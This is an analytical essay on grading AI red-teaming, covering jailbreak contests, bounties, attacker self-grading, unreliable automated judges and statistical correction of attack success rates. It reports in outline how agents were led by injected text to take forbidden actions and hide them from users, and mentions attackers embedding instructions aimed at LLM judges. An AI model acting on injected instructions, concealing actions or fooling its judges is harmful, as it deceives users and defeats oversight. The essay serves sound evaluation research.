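Li and colleagues also had to decide whether to count attacks on Gray Swan's chatbot, Cygnet, that succeeded only after it had detected harmful content. Cygnet's public website ended a conversation at that point, but the version that Scale AI tested let attackers continue. Attackers succeeded on 169 of the 240 requests (70%) before the website would have ended the conversation, and on another 17 only afterward. Counting those 17 would have raised the rate to 78%, but Li and colleagues left them out because users of the public website could not have continued.

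Scale AI had some stake in a high success rate, since it sells human red-teaming and the paper's main finding is that people outperform automated attacks. Requiring the reviewer and GPT-4o to agree was a sensible safeguard. But for a separate test on 43 questions about hazardous biology, the researchers graded every submission by hand because the standard criteria did not suit technical answers. The 51% success rate they reported there depends much more on their own judgement.

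### OpenAI's shared pot

OpenAI's workers tried to make a model break a rule set by its operator, such as never revealing a certain PIN. They attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version trained to resist such attacks, and the trained version with a second AI model monitoring its replies. Each worker attempted ten combinations of system and task type.

OpenAI added $30 to a pot for each worker assigned to a combination, and the workers who succeeded shared it in addition to their base pay. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the pot was usually $510. The only worker to succeed would get all of it, but if all 17 succeeded, they would get $30 each.

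A success against a difficult system therefore earns more from the pot. The table takes the average success rates that Guo and colleagues report and applies them to a group of 17 workers.

| System | Success rate | Expected successes among 17 | Approximate payment for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 6.2 | $83 |
| Trained version | 11.7% | 2.0 | $256 |
| Trained version with monitor | 7.1% | 1.2 | $423 |

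Workers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original. The larger payment may have encouraged them to persist, but people also make more attempts when early ones fail. Microsoft rewarded difficulty more simply in a contest it ran with two research institutions, giving more points for harder levels.

Guo and colleagues also wanted to stop workers from sharing attacks, because sharing would have made individual workers look more capable than they were. With a pot, a worker who gives away a successful attack may have to split the money with more people.

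A shared pot also gives the organiser less reason to reject claims than a fixed bonus does. OpenAI would usually have saved no money by rejecting a claim, because that money would have gone to the other successful workers. If a combination had only one claimed success, though, rejecting it would presumably have left nobody to pay.

Guo and colleagues do not explicitly state how OpenAI checked successes in the human exercise, but it almost certainly used a program. The workers attacked tasks from the IH-Challenge dataset, and the researchers had written Python code for each task to check whether a reply followed the rule. They used the same code to grade an AI attacker in a parallel experiment. If it also graded the workers, they could not have earned anything by exaggerating.

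The researchers tested the grading code on sample replies and reviewed it by hand, but they acknowledge that the automatic tests could not guarantee a correct grader. They also left out tasks that code could not grade objectively, including attempts to elicit forbidden content. OpenAI thus avoided disputes like the one over the pizza-powered Tesla, but we can learn little from the exercise about how to resolve them.

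### Prizes and appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest

In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The judges accepted more than 62,000 of these as violations, or "breaks" in the contest's terminology.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists $171,800 in prizes. Half went to the entrants with the most breaks. Another $45,000 went into pools split equally among all breaks, so a $15,000 pool with 3,000 breaks would pay $5 per break. The first person to break every target behaviour on a given model won $300. Newcomers received $5,000, and the ten entrants with the most breaks could get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or the UK AI Security Institute.

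Gray Swan counted only one break per entrant for each combination of model and behaviour, but entrants could reuse the same attack on other combinations. In the 2026 contest, one entrant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The contest also paid $10,000 for over-refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request, so entrants had a reason to report excessive caution as well as excessive compliance. Their examples had to differ meaningfully from one another.

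A panel of AI judges gave an immediate verdict on each submission. Entrants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart. The UK institute also helped calibrate the AI judges, according to Gray Swan. If an appeal succeeded, the organisers used the original submission time to decide who had been first.

Appeals of this kind correct wrongful rejections but not wrongful acceptances, because entrants have no reason to challenge a decision in their favor. Rivals couldn't challenge those decisions either, because entrants had to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the contest. The appeals may well have made the contest fairer, but they could only raise the number of breaks.

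The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to address wrongful acceptances, but only for part of the data, when they were selecting 4,700 attacks for a benchmark (a standard set of tests for future models). The figure of 62,000 breaks is still based on the more lenient verdicts.

### A contest that paid for brevity

The contest on agent defences offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. In each challenge, $200 went to the entrant with the shortest successful attack. A successful attack also earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (words or parts of words). The highest scorer overall won $8,000.

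The organisers hoped that giving shorter attacks higher scores would keep entrants innovating after their first success. It could also lead entrants to trim an attack that already worked, which improves their score without revealing a new weakness. Records from such a contest should contain many short attacks, but their brevity is weak evidence of how real attackers would behave.

A program graded the attempts by checking what the agent had done. The organisers found that it sometimes made mistakes, so they had human judges rule on appeals.

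To win points, an attack had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and also finish the job its user had requested. The main published results also count attacks that achieved only the first, because the organisers wanted to compare people with automated attacks on the same terms. An attempt that won no points in the contest could therefore count as a success in the research. Using two rules is legitimate, but anyone reusing the data needs to know which rule produced each label.

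### The attacker as filter

In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, entrants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them. The judges accepted 8,648. Entrants no longer graded their own work, but they still chose which attempts were judged, and they left out about three-quarters.

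Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives an attack success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions alone would give 12.8%. The lower figure is correct only if all of the roughly 204,000 unsubmitted attempts failed. If 1% of them were violations, there would be about 2,040 more successes, and the rate would be 3.9%.

Entrants probably overlooked few obvious violations. The judges rejected 87% of submissions, which suggests that entrants were willing to submit doubtful cases. But they may have held back real violations for other reasons, such as having already broken the same model in the same scenario. The organisers could check this by running their automated judges on a random sample of the unsubmitted attempts.

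Entrants in the Adversarial Nibbler contest held back about nine-tenths of their prompts. This check would have taken more work there because the graders were people.

The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would be a rate of 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, which can include several attempts.

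### What the judges in the 2026 contest saw

Most scenarios in the 2026 contest used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read. An AI judge then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one or more criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the attack from the user. To succeed, an attack needed more than 7 on every criterion.

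The AI judge read the conversation without the text that the attacker had inserted. This is a form of blinding, and when the judge is a language model, it also prevents the attacker from hiding instructions to the judge in the attack.

Requiring the attack to be hidden changed the results substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts but hid the attack well enough in only about half of those, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two rates are roughly 2% and 0.5%. Gemini therefore looks about eight times as vulnerable as Claude if the action alone counts, and 17 times as vulnerable under the contest's full rule. These comparisons are rough because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two judges.

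Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. They could show how much the choice matters by also publishing the success rates at 6 and 8.

Entrants didn't know which models they were attacking. The organisers gave each model a different random name for each entrant, partly so that people would not all choose the same one. In the 2025 contest, entrants could be disqualified for trying to identify a model. Hiding the names prevents entrants from favouring or avoiding a model because of its reputation, but they can still learn which models are easy to break.

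The judges ruled on a single response to each attack. When the organisers later repeated some of the successful attacks on the same models, many did not work again. A bug bounty reviewer might have rejected those attacks as irreproducible. But an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem for an agent that handles thousands of emails, so it makes sense to count it, preferably with its success rate.

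### Rules for borderline cases

An organiser can prevent some disputes by writing a more specific rule. The rules in Gray Swan's *def con 33*, for a small contest at the 2025 DEF CON hacker conference, excluded parodies and required the model itself to produce most of the harmful content. The pizza-powered Tesla joke would have failed under those rules. Gray Swan's own staff and invited experts heard appeals after the event, so this contest relied less on outsiders than the one where government experts heard them.

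GSMA, the trade association for mobile networks, gives entrants much less protection in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. It can replace judges or change the criteria at any time without notice, and it will not discuss its decisions. It breaks ties in the ranking by the share of each entrant's submissions that succeed, which mildly deters false claims, but there is no other penalty for a failed attempt.

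At DEF CON in 2024, AI Village ran an event that paid bounties for reports of flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and changed the rules during the event. A change like this can correct a bad rule, but the same report might then be rejected one day and accepted the next, which makes the acceptance rate hard to interpret.

The event's judges also advised entrants on how to improve their submissions. This taught entrants what the judges wanted and probably produced better reports. But a judge who has told someone how to fix a report may find it awkward to reject the new version. An organiser could avoid this problem by having one person give the advice and another make the decision.

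### What a "yes" costs the judge

AI companies also offer bounties for attacks on their own safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions. The target was its constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Two months later, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak made its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

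In these programmes, the company that built the safeguard decides whether an attack has defeated it. The company can easily afford the bounty, but it can still have a reason to reject a claim. Accepting one creates evidence that the safeguard has failed, and the company may have cited that safeguard as a reason a model was safe to release.

The company also has a good reason to accept valid claims, since it would rather learn about a weakness from a researcher than from a criminal. But that reason applies to being honest internally, not necessarily in public. OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it rejected valid claims.

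Companies can have a stake in contests too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund the 2025 contest, which tested their models. Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest and made suggestions about its design, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break.

There is no sign that this influenced the verdicts. The judging was automated, and Opus also did best by a wide margin when the organisers ran a common set of attacks against every model. A sponsor would have more influence over the scenarios, which the organisers chose with several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute.

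Gray Swan sells tools that protect AI systems, so evidence that models are easy to break could help its business. But according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which would presumably prefer their own models to do well. It is hard to predict which of these interests would affect a borderline verdict more.

Contest verdicts also affect later tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on safety tests, draws its attacks from 19 contests. If a lenient judge accepts a weak attack, it could end up in a later test and make new models look safer than they are. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

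## Is an independent judge always better?

Attackers can be decent graders. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which paid no bonus for success, attackers disagreed with independent reviewers on perhaps 26 attacks in 100, while two reviewers disagreed with each other on about 20. An organiser could reasonably doubt that closing such a small gap is worth paying a second set of people.

There are also arguments for self-grading besides cost. Attackers know what they were trying to get, so they may recognise a success that another grader would overlook. Some have expertise or lived experience that an ordinary grader lacks. And if the attacker's verdict is good enough, nobody else has to read the disturbing text. Each of these arguments has some merit, but most of them support consulting attackers more than letting them grade the results.

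### Knowing what the attack was for

Readers are often bad at working out what a writer had in mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked six strangers to label each post. Neither the strangers nor several AI models reached a kappa above 0.45 with the writers' own labels on any emotion. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did somewhat better than others.

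This would be a strong argument for self-grading if red teaming measured intentions. But attackers who grade their own results are judging whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, and they don't have the authority on that that the author of a post has on their own feelings. The same study considers outside readers suitable for labelling toxicity and hate speech, where other people's reactions matter.

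The attacker's intention does matter when a reply has a hidden meaning. Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to mock an ethnic group using a local nickname that sounds like a kind of food. A stranger may see only a rude remark about food. The attacker can explain the nickname in a one-sentence note, and the stranger can still decide whether the remark breaks the rule. OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers for notes on context and on how they chose a risk level (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

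### Expertise

Ahmad and colleagues expect people to need more knowledge to judge AI outputs as models improve. Wan and colleagues noticed the need for such knowledge while labelling responses. Someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. People without the relevant knowledge may also react to wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports harm ratings up to 100 points apart for differently worded versions of the same dangerous request.

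An expert attacker may therefore grade better than an impartial layperson. But an organiser can hire experts who only grade. Google DeepMind did this in *STAR*, where medical professionals judged medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

Experts don't always agree, however. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or giving more weight to keeping the person engaged.

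Clinicians agreed much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated conversations about suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and their reported agreement was 0.77. They had trained together and used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, which may have brought their views closer together. The two studies used different statistics, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the specific items and joint training probably explain much of the difference.

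If a single psychiatrist attacks a chatbot and grades the result, the record will reflect that psychiatrist's philosophy. Nobody will notice, because there is no second rating to compare with the first.

### Lived experience and STAR

*STAR* is the most thorough attempt to use lived experience in red teaming without having people grade their own attacks. In 8,360 conversations in January 2024, 225 people attacked one of Google's models. Their instructions named a rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. When an attack targeted a group, the annotators normally belonged to it, so Black women would rate an attack on Black women.

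If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person from the same group, whom DeepMind called an arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, so the arbitrator did not overrule anyone.

Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each side. Many disputes were about the wording of the rule, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it, or whether bull riding is a "dangerous" activity. Some annotators also excused the chatbot when they thought the attacker had tricked it. Arbitration can therefore show an organiser which words in a rule need a better definition, even when neither side clearly wins.

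At least 198 of the 313 participants in DeepMind's study both attacked and annotated, but none of them saw the same conversation twice. The company paid participants based on time. This setup let people with lived experience do both jobs without grading their own work, so their experience is much less of a reason to allow self-grading.

Group members found more violations than outsiders did, though the difference was clear only for hate speech. Members and outsiders also seem to have noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders more often faulted the chatbot for leaving a user's offensive remark unchallenged. Outsiders also gave the chatbot more credit for refusals and disclaimers.

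Group members were not clearly better at attacking than outsiders. By design, members made half of the attacks on each group. They got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, an organiser who can recruit only a few members of a group should probably ask them to grade rather than attack.

DeepMind may already have the data to test self-grading directly. Attackers recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken the rule before the annotators saw the conversation, but the paper does not compare the two sets of verdicts.

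A later study is less encouraging about recruiting graders by background. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate invented social media posts about immigration, religion or gender. The posts were deliberately ambiguous so that raters' backgrounds would affect the ratings as much as possible. People with relevant experience found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their harm ratings did not clearly differ from other people's.

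A short conversation about participants' own experience made more difference. Before rating anything, some participants discussed a related situation with an AI model, which wrote up their experience for them to consult. They rated harm at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.78 for people who did not have the conversation, and agreed with each other less. Munir and colleagues think the conversation brought relevant experience to mind. They acknowledge that participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, although one might then expect agreement to rise.

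Attacking a chatbot may have a similar effect. In the Korean study of university stereotypes, Kim and colleagues found that participants drew on their own lives to write attacks. One private tutor wrote a scene in which a parent belittles a tutor from a regional university. Work like this may help an attacker notice mild prejudice, or lead the attacker to see prejudice where there is none. Neither study can distinguish between these effects, but an organiser could give independent graders the same kind of preparation without asking them to attack anything.

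### Sparing a second reader

Reading harmful text can be distressing. After 45 minutes of attacking, the Korean participants reported much more distress and thought that other people valued their group less. Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. Independent graders from the same group would have had to read the same insults.

Independent graders would also need a lot of time. *STAR* used 1,614 hours of attacking and 1,622 hours of annotation, so independent grading roughly doubled the hours people spent with the material. Annotation took this long partly because at least two people read each conversation.

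Still, reading the conversations may be less distressing than attacking the model. Ahmad and colleagues point out that red-teamers have to think like adversaries as well as see harmful content. In the Korean study, participants who found the task more frustrating also had a larger rise in negative feelings, so some of the distress may have come from the work of attacking. We can't tell how much, because the study had no group that only read the conversations.

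An organiser can also reduce the reading by having only a sample graded. At the same pace, grading a random fifth of the conversations in *STAR* would have taken about 324 hours. This would be enough to estimate how often attackers' own grades are wrong, though it would not give a verdict on every attack.

### Errors of automated judges

An automated judge has no stake in the verdict and spares people from reading the transcripts, but it can still be badly wrong. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two small models made by Meta. An automated attack had elicited the responses by adding computer-generated text to harmful requests. A human annotator found violations in 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's.

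The table compares the judges' success rates and errors. The last two columns count errors across both models, out of the 48 responses that humans labeled as violations and the 992 they labeled as harmless.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa with human | Missed violations | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
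| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, written criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

A judge can produce a plausible success rate from very poor verdicts. Across both models, OpenAI Moderation reported a rate of 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%. But it found only 13 of the 48 violations, and 45 of the 58 responses it flagged were false alarms. The two rates were close because the false alarms largely offset the missed violations.

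Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, mainly because it missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 violations, most of them fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's gap was statistically significant. The human labels showed no clear difference between the models.

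The paper's first author assigned all of those labels, so another careful annotator might have produced different kappas. The criterion also depended on the request. Instructions for hacking or weapons counted even if they would not work, while fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm. Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore disagreements about the rule, though flagging a refusal is clearly a mistake.

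The judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 39 of the 48 violations were among the 112 they disagreed on. All of them found that a second attack, which altered the models to suppress refusals, worked far better than the first. An automated judge may therefore be good enough to tell a very strong attack from a weak one, but not to rank two similar models.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in Garak, a widely used program that both attacks models and grades the results. Garak mostly grades with simple rules, such as searching for particular words. The researchers regraded the same responses with an AI judge, Grok 4.1. Its grades differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half in six.

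Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as a reference to see which was right. Across those 22 kinds of attack, Garak's own judges matched it 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%, so the reference was decent but imperfect. Simple rules still did better than Grok on four kinds of attack, and a majority vote of three AI models did slightly worse than Grok alone.

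Adding more AI judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. Sometimes the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The test responses were unusually hard to judge, because another automated judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, and people then rated 5,205 of them harmless. The results do not mean that automated judges are close to chance on ordinary transcripts, which include many obvious refusals.

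Attackers can benefit from a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 100. An attacker who gets 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested an automated attack that generated many replies and kept the one most likely to be judged harmful. In one comparison, this attack looked like the best method, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A person who earns a bonus whenever a program accepts an attack could gain in the same way, even without trying to fool the program.

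Automated judges can do much better on a task that suits them. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), an AI judge was compared on 185 sampled responses with a person who had not seen its verdicts, and their agreement on unsafe replies had a kappa of 0.86. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, an AI judge using the same 30-item form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But newer judges are not consistently reliable. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two of them gave success rates about 30% apart on the same models. An organiser therefore needs to check a judge against human labels on the kind of transcript it will grade.

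### When the lab is the judge

An attacker with a success bonus gains when claims are accepted, but a lab that grades attacks on its own model can gain from rejecting them, as can a company that runs a jailbreak bounty.

OpenAI recognises part of this problem. Ahmad and colleagues say that using outside red-teamers strengthens trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". But OpenAI, which is not independent, still makes the final judgement. The red-teamers submit their conversations and say how serious they think each risk is. OpenAI then decides whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output violates it. If no policy applies, OpenAI decides whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

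An attacker's bias towards success and a lab's bias against it do not cancel out if the lab decides last. Suppose an exercise produces 100 borderline outputs, and a neutral grader would count 50 as violations. An attacker who stands to earn a bonus claims 80, including all 50 real ones. If the lab accepts only half of the real violations and none of the others, it records 25. It would also record 25 if the attacker had claimed exactly the right 50.

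No published study appears to compare a lab's verdicts with independent ones on the same red-team claims, so it is unknown how far labs lean toward clean reports. Pollution auditors in Gujarat show that people who benefit from a clean report may produce a false one, but their work is very different from grading red-team claims.

The lab also knows things that outsiders don't, and it can act on problems that no rule covered. While testing GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI treated this as a fault and built safeguards and tests for it. An outside grader with a fixed list of forbidden content might not have counted it as a failure.

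Outside red-teamers can also have conflicts of interest. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a model can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in research or business. Someone who values that access may be reluctant to argue with OpenAI about a rejected claim.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders, which independent graders alone would not provide. In *STAR*, the annotators had no reason to protect the model, but they applied Google's rules, which the company did not publish in full. A lab can influence the number of violations by how it words a rule, even if it never grades a transcript.

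### Which violations need which judge?

The attacker's opinion adds least when a program can check the result, for example whether a model revealed a PIN or an agent deleted an email. Independent grading is also easy in these cases, because running the check takes almost no effort.

Independence matters most for broad rules against things like misinformation or offensive language. Many outputs are arguable under such rules, so even a small stake in the result could change many verdicts, whether the judge is an attacker hoping for a bonus or a lab hoping to release a model. Automated judges are a risky substitute here. Of the 35 violations that OpenAI Moderation missed, 23 were responses to requests for misinformation, which is not one of its categories.

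For hate speech, the best graders are probably members of the targeted group who did not make the attack. The evidence for matching graders to the group is weaker for stereotypes. The attacker's knowledge may matter more for these, because a stereotype can depend on a local meaning or on a pattern across several outputs. The attacker can pass on that knowledge in a note, provided the grader also sees the other outputs.

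Grading a chatbot's advice about suicide or self-harm requires several experts and a detailed form, because one clinician's verdict may depend as much on the clinician as on the chatbot.

The attacker's knowledge is hardest to replace when the output is technical. If a chatbot gives a recipe for a poison and the attacker is the only available chemist, their own grade may be the best evidence there is, even if they have a stake in it. If two chemists are available, each can grade the other's attacks.

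## What do biased grades do to success rates and to training data?

False claims raise the reported success rate and missed violations lower it, but they rarely cancel out. When a model seldom breaks the rule, attackers have many more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a violation than to miss a real one, so even fairly careful attackers tend to overstate the rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues express this as a formula. Let t be the true success rate, r the share of violations that attackers recognise, and f the share of harmless attempts that they wrongly claim as violations. On average:

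Reported rate = r × t + f × (1 − t)

The table shows what would happen in 1,000 attempts if r were 90% and f were 10%.

| True rate | Correct claims | False claims | Reported rate | Share of claims that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 74% | 3% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 18% | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 10.8% | 92% |

When the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 18% to 14%. A developer who had halved the number of violations would appear to have cut it by about a fifth. False claims cause this problem. If attackers made none but still missed 10% of violations, the reported rate would also halve, from 9% to 4.5%.

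### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

True rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

In this example, the corrected rate is (reported rate − 0.1) / 0.8, which turns 18% back into 10% and 14% back into 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. It works the same way when human attackers do the grading.

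An organiser can estimate r and f by having independent graders regrade a sample of attempts, including some that the attackers did not claim as successes. The "true" rate is the rate those graders would have found if they had graded every attempt, and they may disagree with each other.

The correction widens the uncertainty for two reasons. Dividing by 0.8 magnifies any chance error in the reported rate by 25%, and r and f are estimates from a limited sample. Suppose attackers report 14% on 1,000 attempts, and independent graders regrade a random 200 of them and find 10 violations. The uncorrected rate has a 95% margin of error of only about 2 points, but that range excludes the true 5%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected rate a margin of about 6 points, for a range from 0% to 11%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of f.

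In this example, the organiser would do better to ignore the attackers' grades. Ten violations in 200 regraded attempts is also 5%, with a margin of error of only 3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a method, PPI++, that starts from the independent graders' rate and adjusts it using the other grades. Here it would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points, so the attackers' grades would add very little.

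The correction is more useful when an organiser has already measured r and f precisely in earlier work. Reusing those values saves a lot of regrading, but it works only if attackers make grading errors at the same rates in the new exercise.

### When attackers lower their bar

Biased grades are easiest to handle when the error rates r and f stay the same. A safer model will then still get a lower reported success rate on average, and the correction can recover the size of the improvement.

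Self-graders may lower their standard for a model that is hard to break. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, but f rises from 10% to just over 14%. The reported rate stays at 18%, which hides the improvement. Correcting the reported rate with the old value of f still gives 10%, not 5%.

This could be why the workers' own grades and the harm scores showed different trends with model size in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Nobody has compared the workers' error rates on small and large models to check.

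A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge grades 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge recognises 76% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Errors were also uneven in an earlier jailbreaking study, where two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

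Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can produce a confident estimate that the better model is worse. Two AI judges graded answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology exam questions with known answers. With r and f referring to correct answers instead of violations, r − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's for one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 for the other. An organiser comparing two models therefore needs a regraded sample from each.

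Statistical tests don't remove the need for regrading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests on uncorrected judge scores can detect nonexistent differences far more often than the intended 5%. Tests that used some human labels to correct for bias stayed near 5%. A significant difference between two self-graded success rates may likewise come from how the red-teamers graded.

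### Repeated tries

More tries mean more chances for error. An attacker who misreads 5% of harmless replies has a 60% chance of reading ten in a row correctly (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and so a 40% chance of at least one false success. In general, if e is the chance of misreading a harmless reply and K is the number of tries, the chance of at least one false success is:

1 − (1 − e)^K

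This assumes that the errors are independent. But an attacker who misunderstands the rule may misread ten similar replies in the same way. If 5% of attackers misread every reply and the rest misread none, the chance of a false success stays at 5% however many times an attacker tries. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases.

Repeated attempts can also make safer models look worse. Workers in OpenAI's shared-pot exercise averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. If they had graded their own attempts and misread 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success would have been 28% over 33 harmless replies and 41% over 52.

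Real violations also accumulate over repeated tries, so a success rate means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study, in which Llama 2 7B Chat had complied with 31% on a single try. They sent each request 50 times, with the model set to vary its replies widely, and counted a request as a success if any reply complied. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% the earlier study reported for its best attack method. The two studies used different judges, but most of the rise from 31% probably came from asking 50 times.

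### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, should not be compared with three-year survival on another. In red teaming, both rates must be based on the same rule, the same range of harmful goals and the same number of tries. The second, measurement validity, is that the grades must measure those quantities accurately.

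Self-graded exercises often fail the first condition because the attackers supply the rule, and the attackers may also choose the goals. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the data that Anthropic collected from its attackers. They found requests about violent crimes alongside a question about what the AI would write in alphabet soup. A success rate that weights both equally is hard to interpret.

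A fixed list of requests does not guarantee a valid measurement either. Ten of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were about political activities that AI companies' policies supposedly forbid. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten.

Anthropic assigned workers to models at random, which should have spread strict and lenient graders fairly evenly among them. But random assignment cannot correct for workers who change their standards in response to a model's replies, because the model causes the change.

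Comparisons between separate exercises are much weaker. The Korean participants reported success almost twice as often as Anthropic's workers, but the rules, goals, models and attackers all differed, so the gap provides almost no evidence about which chatbots were safer.

The argument does not apply to red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour. A developer can fix a real violation even if many of the other reported violations are false, although sorting through the reports takes time.

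### Violations per person per hour

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper introducing a family of Meta's language models, defines robustness as the average number of prompts each expert created per hour that triggered a violation. This measure depends on the attackers' speed as well as the model's behaviour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of red teaming and improvement.

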